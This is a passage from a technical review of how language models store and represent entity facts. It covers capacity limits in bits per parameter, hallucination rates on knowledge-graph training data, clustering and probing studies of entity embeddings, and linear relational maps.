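Their totals do not support that conclusion. Every entity in the experiment was a single token with its own trainable vector, so adding entities automatically added parameters to the token table:

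| Facts | Smallest width | Share of parameters outside the token table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 32% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 8% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 1% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

When every parameter is counted, capacity levels off at about 2.2 bits per parameter, close to the figure for biographies. The table of entity vectors had come to hold nearly all of the stored information.

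Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while reducing the number of entities from 9,216 to 96 and raising the number of relations from 1 to 96. With far fewer entity vectors, the required width rose from 6 to 45. Counting all parameters, the bits per parameter hardly changed, at 2.2 at one extreme and 1.8 at the other, even though most of the parameters were now in the transformer layer. Ordinary language models have fixed vocabularies and do not get a new vector for every new entity, so this logarithmic law for width does not carry over to them directly.

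Poor training can also look like a lack of capacity. When the team tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as $N^{0.75}$, and the layer's parameter count grew faster than the number of facts.

Depth helped less than width. At width 8, a one-layer model stored 730 facts and a 16-layer model stored 4,850, or 6.6 times as many with 16 times the layers. But the deeper models needed most of their training budget to converge and might have stored more with longer training. Allen-Zhu and Li saw no such disadvantage for depth in their much larger models.

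Interference depends on whether a larger model fills its extra capacity. A larger model trained on the same facts as a smaller one, as in the Pythia family, has more room for each fact. But nobody has counted the bits of factual information in Pythia's training text, so we don't know how much of its capacity each Pythia model uses.

### Hallucination on known training data

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, measured errors instead of bits. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on triples from Google's database of facts, showing each triple once per epoch. The models were then given a subject and relation and had to supply the object. An answer counted as a hallucination if the training data did not pair that object with the subject and relation.

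On a fixed set of triples, larger models and longer training led to fewer hallucinations. At the same model size and number of epochs, increasing the set from about 6.5 million triples to 65 million led to more hallucinations. More text usually improves a language model, but here each additional triple was another fact to memorise, and few could be inferred from the rest. Every model hallucinated on at least half of the questions about triples it had not seen.

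Models needed 20 or more epochs to reach their lowest hallucination rate on the training data, whereas developers typically train on ordinary text for one or a few. Training for that long eventually made answers about unseen triples worse. Even then, the largest model hallucinated on about 5% of the smaller training set, although it was about ten times larger than the standard compute-efficient size for that amount of data.

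Limited capacity is probably not the main cause of these remaining errors. The model had about 250 parameters per triple, nearly four times as many as needed according to Lu and colleagues' Wikidata estimate. Much of the 5% came from sampling, which sometimes selects a less likely answer. Always choosing the most likely token reduced the rate to about 1.5%, but it made answers less complete when a question had several correct objects, such as a paper's authors.

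Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to flag hallucinated answers. The best detectors were copies of the language model with all their weights retrained for the task. Accuracy rose with the size of the model being checked, but accuracy is a poor measure when errors are rare. If only 5% of answers are wrong, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. The team therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. By this measure, detection got worse as the language model grew, and the team concluded that larger models' errors are harder to detect.

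However, the team's interpretation overlooks that precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 94% of its flags are correct, but if only 5% of answers are wrong, 46% are. The result shows that a flag is less trustworthy when it concerns a larger model's answer, but not that a larger model's individual errors look more like correct answers.

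### Sharing the budget among real entities

Facts about real entities are related to one another and vary in frequency, and both properties affect how much a model can store. Lu and colleagues tested whether redundant facts take less capacity to store. Learning a company's type together with the code for that type improved recall of both. But learning a fact in both directions, from company to legal representative and back, took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts.

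This inefficiency may partly reflect training. In experiments by Basareh and colleagues, symmetric relations (if A is B's sibling, B is A's) required less width than random facts after extensive tuning, but the same width with limited tuning.

Lu and colleagues also found that models memorized frequent facts preferentially, and that facts learned later overwrote earlier ones. A model has fewer chances to relearn overwritten facts about rare entities, which is consistent with released models recalling rare facts less well. Experiments that use random biographies, each seen equally often, cannot show how a model divides its capacity between famous and obscure people.

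Two models can store the same number of facts but arrange their entities differently. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) trained one-layer models on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 random facts each. Training could adjust the subjects' vectors in one version, but in the other they were frozen at their random starting values, so the model had to store the facts in its other weights. With 16 facts per subject, the adjustable version achieved perfect recall at width 128, while the frozen version needed width 512.

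When the subject vectors were adjustable, each became approximately a sum of the vectors for its answers, and the MLP learned to pick out the one that answered the question. Subjects with an answer in common therefore share a component, whereas the frozen subject vectors contain no information about the answers. When the team wrote new facts into the adjustable vectors, the MLP answered many questions about them without retraining.

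The two versions also make different errors when overloaded. At widths of 24 to 48, between 78% and 84% of the adjustable version's errors were answers to a different question about the same subject. At similar accuracy, the frozen version made this kind of error about half as often. An overloaded model may therefore mix up the facts about one entity more than it mixes up entities with each other. But all 16 relations shared one pool of answers, so answer type could not rule out a wrong answer, as it could rule out a profession as someone's birthplace.

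At width 512, both versions recalled all 65,536 facts, so counting stored bits would not have distinguished them. They represented their subjects differently, but only measuring the vectors themselves could show this.

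## Clustering studies: whether larger models keep entities apart

In a clustering study, researchers collect a model's vectors for many mentions of each entity and check whether the vectors group by entity. *Geometric Locality of Entity Embeddings in Masked Language Models* (Sakata, Yokoi and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to models that fill in masked words and found that one of them, BERT, could distinguish about 70% of entities from other concepts. The later study by Sakata and colleagues, which defined mention ambiguity and mention variability, covers five models that write from left to right, from GPT-2 to Llama-2 13B. It provides the most detailed clustering evidence on named entities, but comparisons between its models depend on how one corrects for the different numbers of dimensions in their vectors.

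### How purity measures separation

The data came from ZELDA, a collection of texts with labels that link each name to an entity. Removing entities with fewer than five mentions left 7,877 entities, 24,289 different names and 164,516 sentences. Each sentence was given to the model twice in a row, so a name's vector could also reflect the words after the name. The scores may therefore overstate how well a model separates entities when it processes each sentence only once, as it normally does.

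To score the vectors, the team averaged each entity's vectors to get its centroid, then assigned every vector to the cluster of the entity with the nearest centroid. The purity of a cluster is the share of its vectors that belong to its most common entity. The inverse purity of an entity is the share of its vectors that were assigned to its own cluster.

Suppose there are eight mentions of Barack Obama and four of Michelle Obama. Six of Barack's vectors are nearest to his own centroid and two are nearest to hers, while all four of Michelle's are nearest to her own. Barack's cluster then has a purity of 6/6, or 1.0, but his inverse purity is 6/8, or 0.75, because some of his mentions have strayed. Michelle's cluster has a purity of 4/6, or 0.67, because it contains two intruders, but her inverse purity is 1.0. The study combines the two measures in an F1 score:

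$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{purity} \times \text{inverse purity}}{\text{purity} + \text{inverse purity}}$$

This gives 0.86 for Barack and 0.80 for Michelle. Over all 12 mentions, both purity and inverse purity are 10/12, so the overall F1 is 0.83.

### Why wider models can look better for free

Vectors that contain no information about entities can also get a high F1 score if they are long enough. Sakata and colleagues gave every mention its own random vector and compared the result with real models at various numbers of dimensions:

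| Dimensions | Random vectors | GPT-2 | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | – | 0.96 |
| 4,096 | 0.99 | – | 0.93 |

At 4,096 dimensions, the full width of Llama-2 7B, random vectors outscore the language model.

This happens because every vector is included in the average that defines its own centroid. Suppose each entity has $m$ mentions, and every coordinate of every vector is an independent random number with variance 1. The squared distance from a vector to its own centroid is then $d(1 - 1/m)$ on average, while the squared distance to any other centroid is $d(1 + 1/m)$. The difference, $2d/m$, grows in proportion to the width $d$, but chance fluctuations in the distances are about $2\sqrt{d/m}$, so they grow only with the square root of $d$. For a vector's own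 centroid to be closer than nearly 8,000 others, the difference must be about four times the fluctuations, which requires roughly $16m$ dimensions. ZELDA has an average of 21 mentions per entity, so random vectors should begin to score well at around 340 dimensions, as they do in the table.

GPT-2 has a width of 768 and Llama-2 13B has a width of 5,120, so a comparison at full width would favour the larger model even if neither had learned anything about entities. This advantage is separate from the theoretical $1/\sqrt{d}$ decline in overlap, which would be a real reduction in interference.

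Sakata and colleagues dealt with the problem by reducing all the models' vectors to 20 dimensions, where random vectors score close to zero. They used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds directions along which entities differ a lot compared with the spread among mentions of the same entity. If the mentions of Marie and Pierre Curie form two long parallel strips, LDA keeps the direction across the strips and discards the one along them. Because LDA uses the entity labels to choose these directions, the resulting scores are closer to a measure of what a linear probe can extract than of how the original vectors cluster.

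The team also generated the random baseline's vectors directly in 20 dimensions instead of reducing them from 4,096, so the baseline does not show how much separation LDA would find by chance. With more than 160,000 vectors, that chance separation is probably small, but it increases with the width of the model.

A simpler remedy is to leave each vector out of its own centroid when measuring the distance between them, which removes the unfair advantage at its source. Another is to shuffle the entity labels and see what score remains. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, developed such a correction for scores that compare two models, but the same idea works for purity. They shuffle the data many times, find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the observed score $s$:

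$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

If two models both score 0.90, but the threshold is 0.20 for the narrow one and 0.80 for the wide one, their corrected scores are 0.88 and 0.50.

Sakata and colleagues also reported the adjusted Rand index, which subtracts the agreement expected from a random grouping, and found a similar ranking of models. This index does not solve the width problem, because even random vectors end up nearest to their own centroids when they have many dimensions. The grouping then matches the labels, and the index is high.

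### What the five models show

Over the whole dataset, 20-dimensional vectors from GPT-2 and FastText both score 0.85, even though FastText gives each word the same vector in every context. Most names in ordinary text refer to one entity and are written much the same way each time, so recognising the name is usually enough to identify the entity.

The team therefore plotted F1 against the difficulty of the names and took the area under the curve, where 1 means perfect separation at every level of difficulty. For ambiguity they used 602 names shared by 1,386 entities. The table gives each model's score at its best layer, after reduction to 20 dimensions:

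| Vectors | Width | Layers | Ambiguous names | Variable names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random for each mention | – | – | 0.666 | 0.003 |
| One random vector per name | – | – | 0.375 | 0.413 |
| FastText | – | – | 0.352 | 0.611 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 12 | 0.801 | 0.663 |
| Llama-2 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 0.877 | 0.818 |
| Llama-2 13B | 5,120 | 40 | 0.888 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 0.878 | 0.833 |
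| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 0.886 | 0.826 |

All five models beat the baselines, but GPT-2's lead is modest. On ambiguous names, random vectors score 0.67, probably because each name has only two or three candidate entities. On variable names, GPT-2 is only 0.05 ahead of FastText. Every model has trouble when the same entity has very dissimilar names, such as the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which also appears as "Taugrés". Llama-2 7B scores only 0.5 on such cases.

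Separation develops early in the network. For ambiguous names, Llama-2 7B's F1 rises from 0.38 at layer 0, where the vectors contain no context, to 0.81 after one layer and 0.87 at layer 8. For variable names, it rises from 0.29 to 0.82 by layer 7, then falls to 0.64 at the last layer, perhaps because the later layers prepare to predict the next word. Across the whole dataset, F1 peaks at about a fifth of the model's depth. The last layer still separates the two Georgias about as well as any other layer, but it is much worse than layer 7 at grouping different names for one team. A study that examines only the last layer could therefore miss most of what a model does to group an entity's names.

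The gain from GPT-2 to Llama-2 7B is 0.08 for ambiguous names and 0.16 for variable ones, but size is only one possible cause, because the models come from different families and years. Llama-2 7B and 13B are more comparable, and the gains between them are only 0.011 and 0.021. Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B have the same width and depth as Llama-2 7B, yet they beat it by up to 0.009 on ambiguous names and 0.015 on variable ones. Almost doubling the number of parameters therefore made little more difference than switching to another model of about the same size.

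Even these small gains depend on the choice of layer. The 13B model has more layers, and taking the best score from more layers tends to give a higher result. A quarter of the way through each network (layer 8 of 32 and layer 10 of 40), the 13B model scores 0.020 higher on ambiguous names but 0.007 lower on variable ones. The study does not report how much scores vary between training runs, which makes such differences hard to judge.

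Other work on model geometry also suggests caution about drawing conclusions from so few models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that batch size and weight decay strongly affect effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions a model uses. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between a prompt's token vectors resemble distances along a branching tree. It finds that the number of parameters predicts this resemblance only weakly, and that the direction of the size effect varies with the kind of text. Neither study measures the separation of entities, but both show that training choices or subject matter can outweigh size. Because Sakata and colleagues tested one small model and four that are close to each other in size, their data are equally consistent with a large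 early gain from scale that then levels off and with a gain from better training.

### Whether separation affects answers

If clusters affect a model's behaviour, the model should give more consistent answers about entities whose names have similar vectors. Sakata and colleagues tested this in Llama-2 7B with 20 organisations whose names were similar and 20 whose names were very different. They put each name into prompts such as "[X] was founded in" and measured how often the model gave its most common answer for that organisation. The average was 71% for the organisations with similar names and 39% for the others.

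The test did not measure how close these organisations' vectors were, so scattered vectors are only one possible explanation for the inconsistent answers. Unusual names may also be rarer in the training data. The number of names affects the measure too, because an organisation with two names cannot score below 50%, while one with ten can score 10%. Inconsistent answers were often close to each other, as when the model dated the Holy Cross Brothers to 1847 and the Brothers of Holy Cross to 1845. The vectors for the two names could therefore encode the same rough period but not the same exact date.

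A second test used Llama-2 13B and about 7,800 entities. The team asked the model, for example, whether "X" referred to San Diego or San Francisco, after replacing "X" with the vector of a San Diego mention. The wrong option was always the nearest neighbouring entity. With vectors from layer 4, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The vectors evidently contain information about identity that the model can use.

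However, an entity's F1 score had a correlation of only 0.18 with accuracy on this test, so differences in separation account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The model identifies better-separated entities slightly more accurately, but a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 in F1 is almost no help in predicting how many mistakes a larger model will avoid.

### Single tokens and words in context

Another group of studies finds that larger models keep some things less separate. For *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) trained small transformers with widths of 64, 128 and 256 to turn sentences into formal queries or logical expressions. They labelled each vector with its token, part of speech and bigram (the pair of adjacent tokens it belonged to). For every label, they divided each dimension into bins and compared the distribution of that label's vectors with that of all the others.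 The disentanglement score is 0 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 1 if they don't overlap.

In the wider models, tokens and parts of speech were more entangled, but bigrams were less entangled. These changes would both occur if wider models add more context to each vector. Occurrences of "bank" would then spread out and overlap with other words, while those of "river bank" and "savings bank" would form tighter groups. Across ten runs of the medium-sized model, bigram disentanglement had a correlation of 0.65 with performance on sentences that combined familiar words in new ways.

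Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, extended the analysis to Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using 256,000 sentences from Wikipedia. The models range in width from 128 to 5,120, so Conklin split every vector into blocks of 32 numbers and averaged the results over blocks. Each measurement therefore uses the same number of dimensions, as the reduction to 20 dimensions ensures for purity. As the models grew, pairs and triples of tokens became more disentangled, and a smaller share of the information in the vectors depended on the current token alone. Because the Pythia models share their training data, this is better evidence for an effect of size than a comparison between GPT-2 and Llama.

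The Pythia analysis had no part-of-speech labels, and Conklin instead reports the fall in token disentanglement for a set of BERT models whose width and depth vary independently. Increasing either made tokens more entangled, but only greater width clearly improved the separation of pairs and triples.

The two trends may work together for a name such as "Marie Curie". The token "Curie" occurs in the names of both Marie and Pierre, so its vectors should spread out if the model is to tell them apart. This spread can count as greater entanglement by the token measure. The bigram measure uses separate labels for "Marie Curie" and "Pierre Curie", which a larger model should separate better. A finding that larger models entangle tokens is therefore not evidence that they confuse one person with another.

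But Conklin did not test entities, and bigram labels are a poor substitute for entity labels. Most pairs in ordinary text are sequences like "of the", and many names are longer than three tokens. "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" also get different labels, even when they refer to the same person. A model that keeps those two phrases far apart gets a better disentanglement score but a worse inverse purity. "In Georgia" has the same label whether it refers to the country or the state, so separating the two meanings does not improve a model's score.

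### When measures of geometry disagree

Distances between vectors are useful to a model only if later steps respond to them. Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, tested whether the distances within a layer match the directions the output matrix uses to predict the next token. In seven Pythia models and three from other families, the match at the best layer was 9 to 24 standard deviations better than for random sets of directions. During training, models with widths up to 1,024 gradually lost this match in their late layers, even as their predictions improved, while models with widths of 2,048 or more kept it.

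The cut-off falls between Pythia 410M and the wider but shallower Pythia 1.0B, so extra depth can't explain the difference. Xu found that in the narrow models a few dominant directions had moved away from what the output matrix uses, and that removing them restored the match, so the predictive structure was still there but hidden. In a clustering study, such directions could make a small model's entities look more mixed than they are for prediction.

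This result deserves limited weight because in November 2026 Xu replaced the paper with a rewritten version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), whose main text omits the finding about scale. In the new version, Xu warns more generally that two vectors can be close together and still lead to different answers. Xu changed the final vector in each of ten models along the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. These changes moved token scores less overall than random changes of equal length did, but on average they altered the prediction several times as much, because the model's leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass", differ along those directions. Xu tested only the last layer, and it is unknown whether the same holds at the earlier layers where entities are most separate.

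Two standard measures can rank the same pair of models differently. The LessWrong post *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* uses features from sparse autoencoders to compare GPT-2 Small with Gemma 2 9B on 688 short texts. The texts express the same content in different forms, so the post compares topics rather than entities. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.503 between texts on the same topic and 0.137 between texts on different topics. In Gemma, the figures were 0.825 and 0.695, so the gap shrank from 0.366 to 0.130.

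By that measure, the larger model separates topics less. The post also reports silhouette scores, which compare each text's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. Grouping by topic scored higher than grouping by form by 0.042 in the smaller model and 0.080 in the larger one, so by this measure the larger model separates topics more. Gemma activates far more features per text than GPT-2, and many of them are active on most texts. A component shared by all texts raises every cosine similarity and narrows the differences between those similarities, but it doesn't change the distances between texts.

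### Whether larger models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reported that as vision models and language models grow, their distances between items become more alike. It proposed that models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If this is true of entities, different large models should place the same entities near each other. That would not show that larger models keep entities apart, because two models could both give Marie and Pierre Curie the same vector.

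Sakata and colleagues looked for convergence by computing the similarity between every pair of mentions in each model, then correlating these similarities across models. The Llama and Mistral models resembled each other more than any of them resembled GPT-2, which the team took as support for the hypothesis. But GPT-2 was both the only small model and the oldest, so the newer models could be alike because of similar training data rather than size.

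Gröger and colleagues showed that much of the earlier evidence for convergence was an artefact of the models' width and depth. Some measures of similarity rise with the ratio of dimensions to samples, even when two sets of vectors are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. The team re-examined 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model on 1,024 images and their captions. Correcting for these effects lowered the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's performance from 0.86 to 0.45. The overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours, which is much less sensitive to width, kept a correlation of about 0.85.

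Sakata and colleagues used 20 dimensions, up to 100,000 mentions and one layer per model, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to them. The weakness of their comparison is the choice of models.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a reply to Gröger and colleagues, found that models converged on which items are related, at both local and global scales, but much less on exact distances. It argues that the distinction between local and global structure is not the important one. Applied to entities, this would mean that larger models increasingly agree that Pierre is one of Marie's neighbours without agreeing on how far apart the two are, which is what matters for interference.

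*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) found that the representations of 16 language models agreed far less on close neighbours than on the overall arrangement of sentences, with an average correlation between models of about 0.10 for the closest pairs of sentences and about 0.53 for all pairs. This is compatible with convergence among neighbours, because Wu and Khosla measured the level of agreement, while Gröger and colleagues measured how it changes with capability. Wu and Khosla also tested groups of sentences that kept the same relations but changed the entities. Agreement was 0.44 within these groups and 0.48 across unrelated sentences, so the models' representations agree on differences between entities almost as much as on differences in general. However, Wu and Khosla averaged the vectors of all the tokens in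 a sentence, which mixes the name with everything said about it.

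## Probing studies: what can be read from an entity's activations

Researchers train a probe to find directions in a model's activations that predict one chosen property of an entity, such as a city's latitude or a musician's instrument. Probing can therefore show whether larger models encode more about each entity. It does not show whether an entity's vectors form a group, which clustering studies measure, because a model can encode a property well without separating the entities that share it.

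### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's vectors for place names contain the places' coordinates. They run each name through the model, save the vector at its last token, and stack the $n$ vectors of width $d$ into a matrix $A$. The true latitudes and longitudes form a second matrix $Y$. Ridge regression then finds the weights $W$ that best turn one into the other:

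$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2 = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in its training sample. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The language model does not change while the probe is trained.

The researchers then test the probe on places that were not in its training data. The usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

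A high probe score shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. A probe for birthplace might rely on the ending of a surname, which the model encodes for spelling but doesn't use when answering questions about birthplace. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

A probe can also build a property that the model does not represent. Suppose the model has a direction $u_c$ for each country $c$, and that $x \cdot u_c$ is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. If $\ell_c$ is the country's average latitude, a probe can predict latitude as

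$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \ell_c \,(x \cdot u_c)$$

The map is then in the probe's weights, and the model has only a list of countries.

### Places and dates in larger models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes of this kind on six sets of names. Three sets contained places, with 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three contained 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 newspaper headlines with their publication dates. The study covered six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three Llama-2 models.

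Accuracy rose with size in both families. For Llama-2, the probes gave these $R^2$ scores 60% of the way through each network:

| Property | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Coordinates, United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
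| Headline date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Probes on Llama-2 70B had about a quarter less squared error than probes on the 7B model for world places, and almost half less for release dates. For places in New York, where most of the schools, churches and bridges are obscure, even the probe on the 70B model left 64% of the variation unexplained. Probes also did much better on Llama-2 than on Pythia, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to training data, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

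A probe could learn its own map from a list of countries, so Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. They measured proximity error, the share of places that the probe puts closer to the target's true location than it puts the target itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving a country out raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.170 for the 7B model and from 0.071 to 0.164 for the 70B model, so the larger model was hardly better. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. Leaving out people who died in a given century made almost no difference at either model size.

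The study also tested probes on types of entity left out of their training data. A probe trained without one type of place could still locate such places fairly well, so the model uses similar directions for the positions of, say, cities and lakes. Probes for release dates transferred less well between songs, films and books, partly because these types have different average dates. The first few principal components of the activations (the directions along which they vary most) grouped names by type. The study gives no score for this grouping, so it doesn't show whether larger models separate types better.

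Some evidence suggests that the models use this information. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2 7B whose activity follows release dates. Fixing its activation at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. They did not repeat this experiment on models of other sizes.

### How much detail a coordinate probe measures

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reproduced the Llama-2 7B results and compared them with static vectors, which summarise the words that tend to appear near a given word and, like those of FastText, are the same in every context. The comparison used two kinds, an average of the vectors for the words in a name and a single vector for the entity's Wikipedia article:

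| Vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors have an advantage because their entities are already identified, while a language model has to infer which entity a name refers to. Still, these vectors show that word associations alone can support most of the probe's performance.

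Another of Barenholtz's baselines matters more for whether models represent places distinctly. It used only the country each place was in, predicted that country's average position, and scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A model that gave all towns in the same country the same vector could therefore beat Llama-2 7B on this test. A rise in $R^2$ with scale is evidence that larger models are better at assigning places to countries, but they could still confuse towns within a country, such as Lyon and Marseille.

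Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2 7B and 0.20 for Pythia 2.8B, but these numbers understate what the activations contain. When Barenholtz removed everything that a linear map could predict from the country and trained new probes on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.47. The original probes had evidently captured mainly the differences between countries. The gap between the two models also shrank from 0.15 to 0.08, so part of the smaller model's apparent lack of local detail came from the measurement.

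A wider model also gives its probe more input dimensions, but this explains little of the difference between these two. Reducing every vector to 300 dimensions lowered $R^2$ by no more than 0.03. Holding out whole continents lowered it far more, and every type of vector, including Llama-2 7B's, then did worse than guessing the average location. Barenholtz did not test the 13B or 70B models, which might generalise better.

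Linear probes are also poorly suited to some properties. Places at 179° east and 179° west are neighbours, but a linear probe treats their longitudes as opposite extremes. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) addresses this problem. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for curved structure in Llama-2 7B by fitting several smooth functions of release date or location instead of the raw numbers.

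### Linear maps from subjects to facts

Most facts about entities are not numbers. To complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", a model applies many non-linear steps to the vector at "Davis". *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tests when a single linear map can replace those steps, using linear relational embeddings, a method that Hernandez and colleagues applied to transformers in 2023.

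Let $s$ be the subject's vector in a middle layer, $o$ the final vector from which the model predicts the answer, and $F$ the model's own computation from one to the other. The method approximates $F$ by

$$o \approx Ws + b, \qquad W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s_i}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(F(s_i) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s_i} s_i\right)$$

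The derivative is a matrix that describes how a small change in each coordinate of the subject's vector affects each coordinate of the output. Merullo and colleagues averaged it over eight examples of a relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments. If the same $W$ and $b$ also work for other musicians, the relation is close to linear. They also multiplied $W$ by a factor tuned for each relation.

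Two scores measure how well the map works. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map gives the same first token as the full model. Causality tests whether the map can steer the model. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers take the output vector $o'$ of a guitarist and change the subject's vector by

$$\Delta s = W^{+}(o' - o)$$

where $W^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. The causality score is the share of such edits that produce the intended answer. Because it depends on the model's response, it is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe. Merullo and colleagues preferred it for another reason as well: a model early in training may give the same answer to every question, which makes high faithfulness easy to achieve.

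The researchers took 25 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, from capital cities to people's mothers, and dropped one from the analysis because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". They then counted how often each subject and object occurred together in the training data of three models. These were GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and two versions of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. For the OLMo models, the researchers could search the training sequences directly and test eight checkpoints.

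Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences in a relation, higher than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) alone. Once the average passed a certain threshold, causality was typically above 0.9, which the team counts as nearly linear:

| Model | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J 6B | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

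The stage of training made little difference, so a relation that passed the co-occurrence threshold early in training was likely to be nearly linear early too. The larger OLMo model needed a quarter as many co-occurrences as the smaller one, which suggests that larger models form this linear structure from fewer examples.

Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish an effect of size. GPT-J and OLMo-7B are nearly the same size, but their thresholds differ by a factor of two, so training data or methods may also account for much of the fourfold gap. The two OLMo models come from different releases. Counting co-occurrences in whole documents, as the team had to do for GPT-J, slightly inflates the numbers. The thresholds are also averages over relations, and common relations such as a country's capital may be easier to represent for other reasons. Nobody has retrained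 the same model with the frequencies changed.

A model can know facts without representing them linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars after seeing five examples, but the causality score for that relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. Rare facts may therefore be represented in a less regular form that a linear probe would miss.

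Later work has complicated the link with frequency. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) examined 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B and found a correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness. The study used faithfulness instead of causality and correlated ranks instead of raw values, so its result does not directly contradict the earlier one. It also found a better predictor. Before asking any question, the researchers put each name into the prompt "{} is known for" and measured how highly the model's eventual answer ranked in a readout of the entity's vector. This score had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, with no clear trend by size.

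Faithfulness depends more on the kind of fact than on the kind of entity. For people, it was 95% for an athlete's sport and 7% for a person's father. For countries, it was 88% for the capital and 40% for the currency. Some high scores are less impressive than they look, because the test compares only first tokens. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they had studied began with "University".

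Within a single relation, the linear map's accuracy also seems to depend on how well known the entity is. Rohweder and colleagues chose 22 countries whose capital and largest city the model named correctly. The map reproduced the capital for seven of the nine countries in the original dataset but only five of the 13 they had added, which appear less often in text. Obscure names could also take on the associations of better-known ones. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token in the readout was the start of a word about whistleblowing, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for that work.

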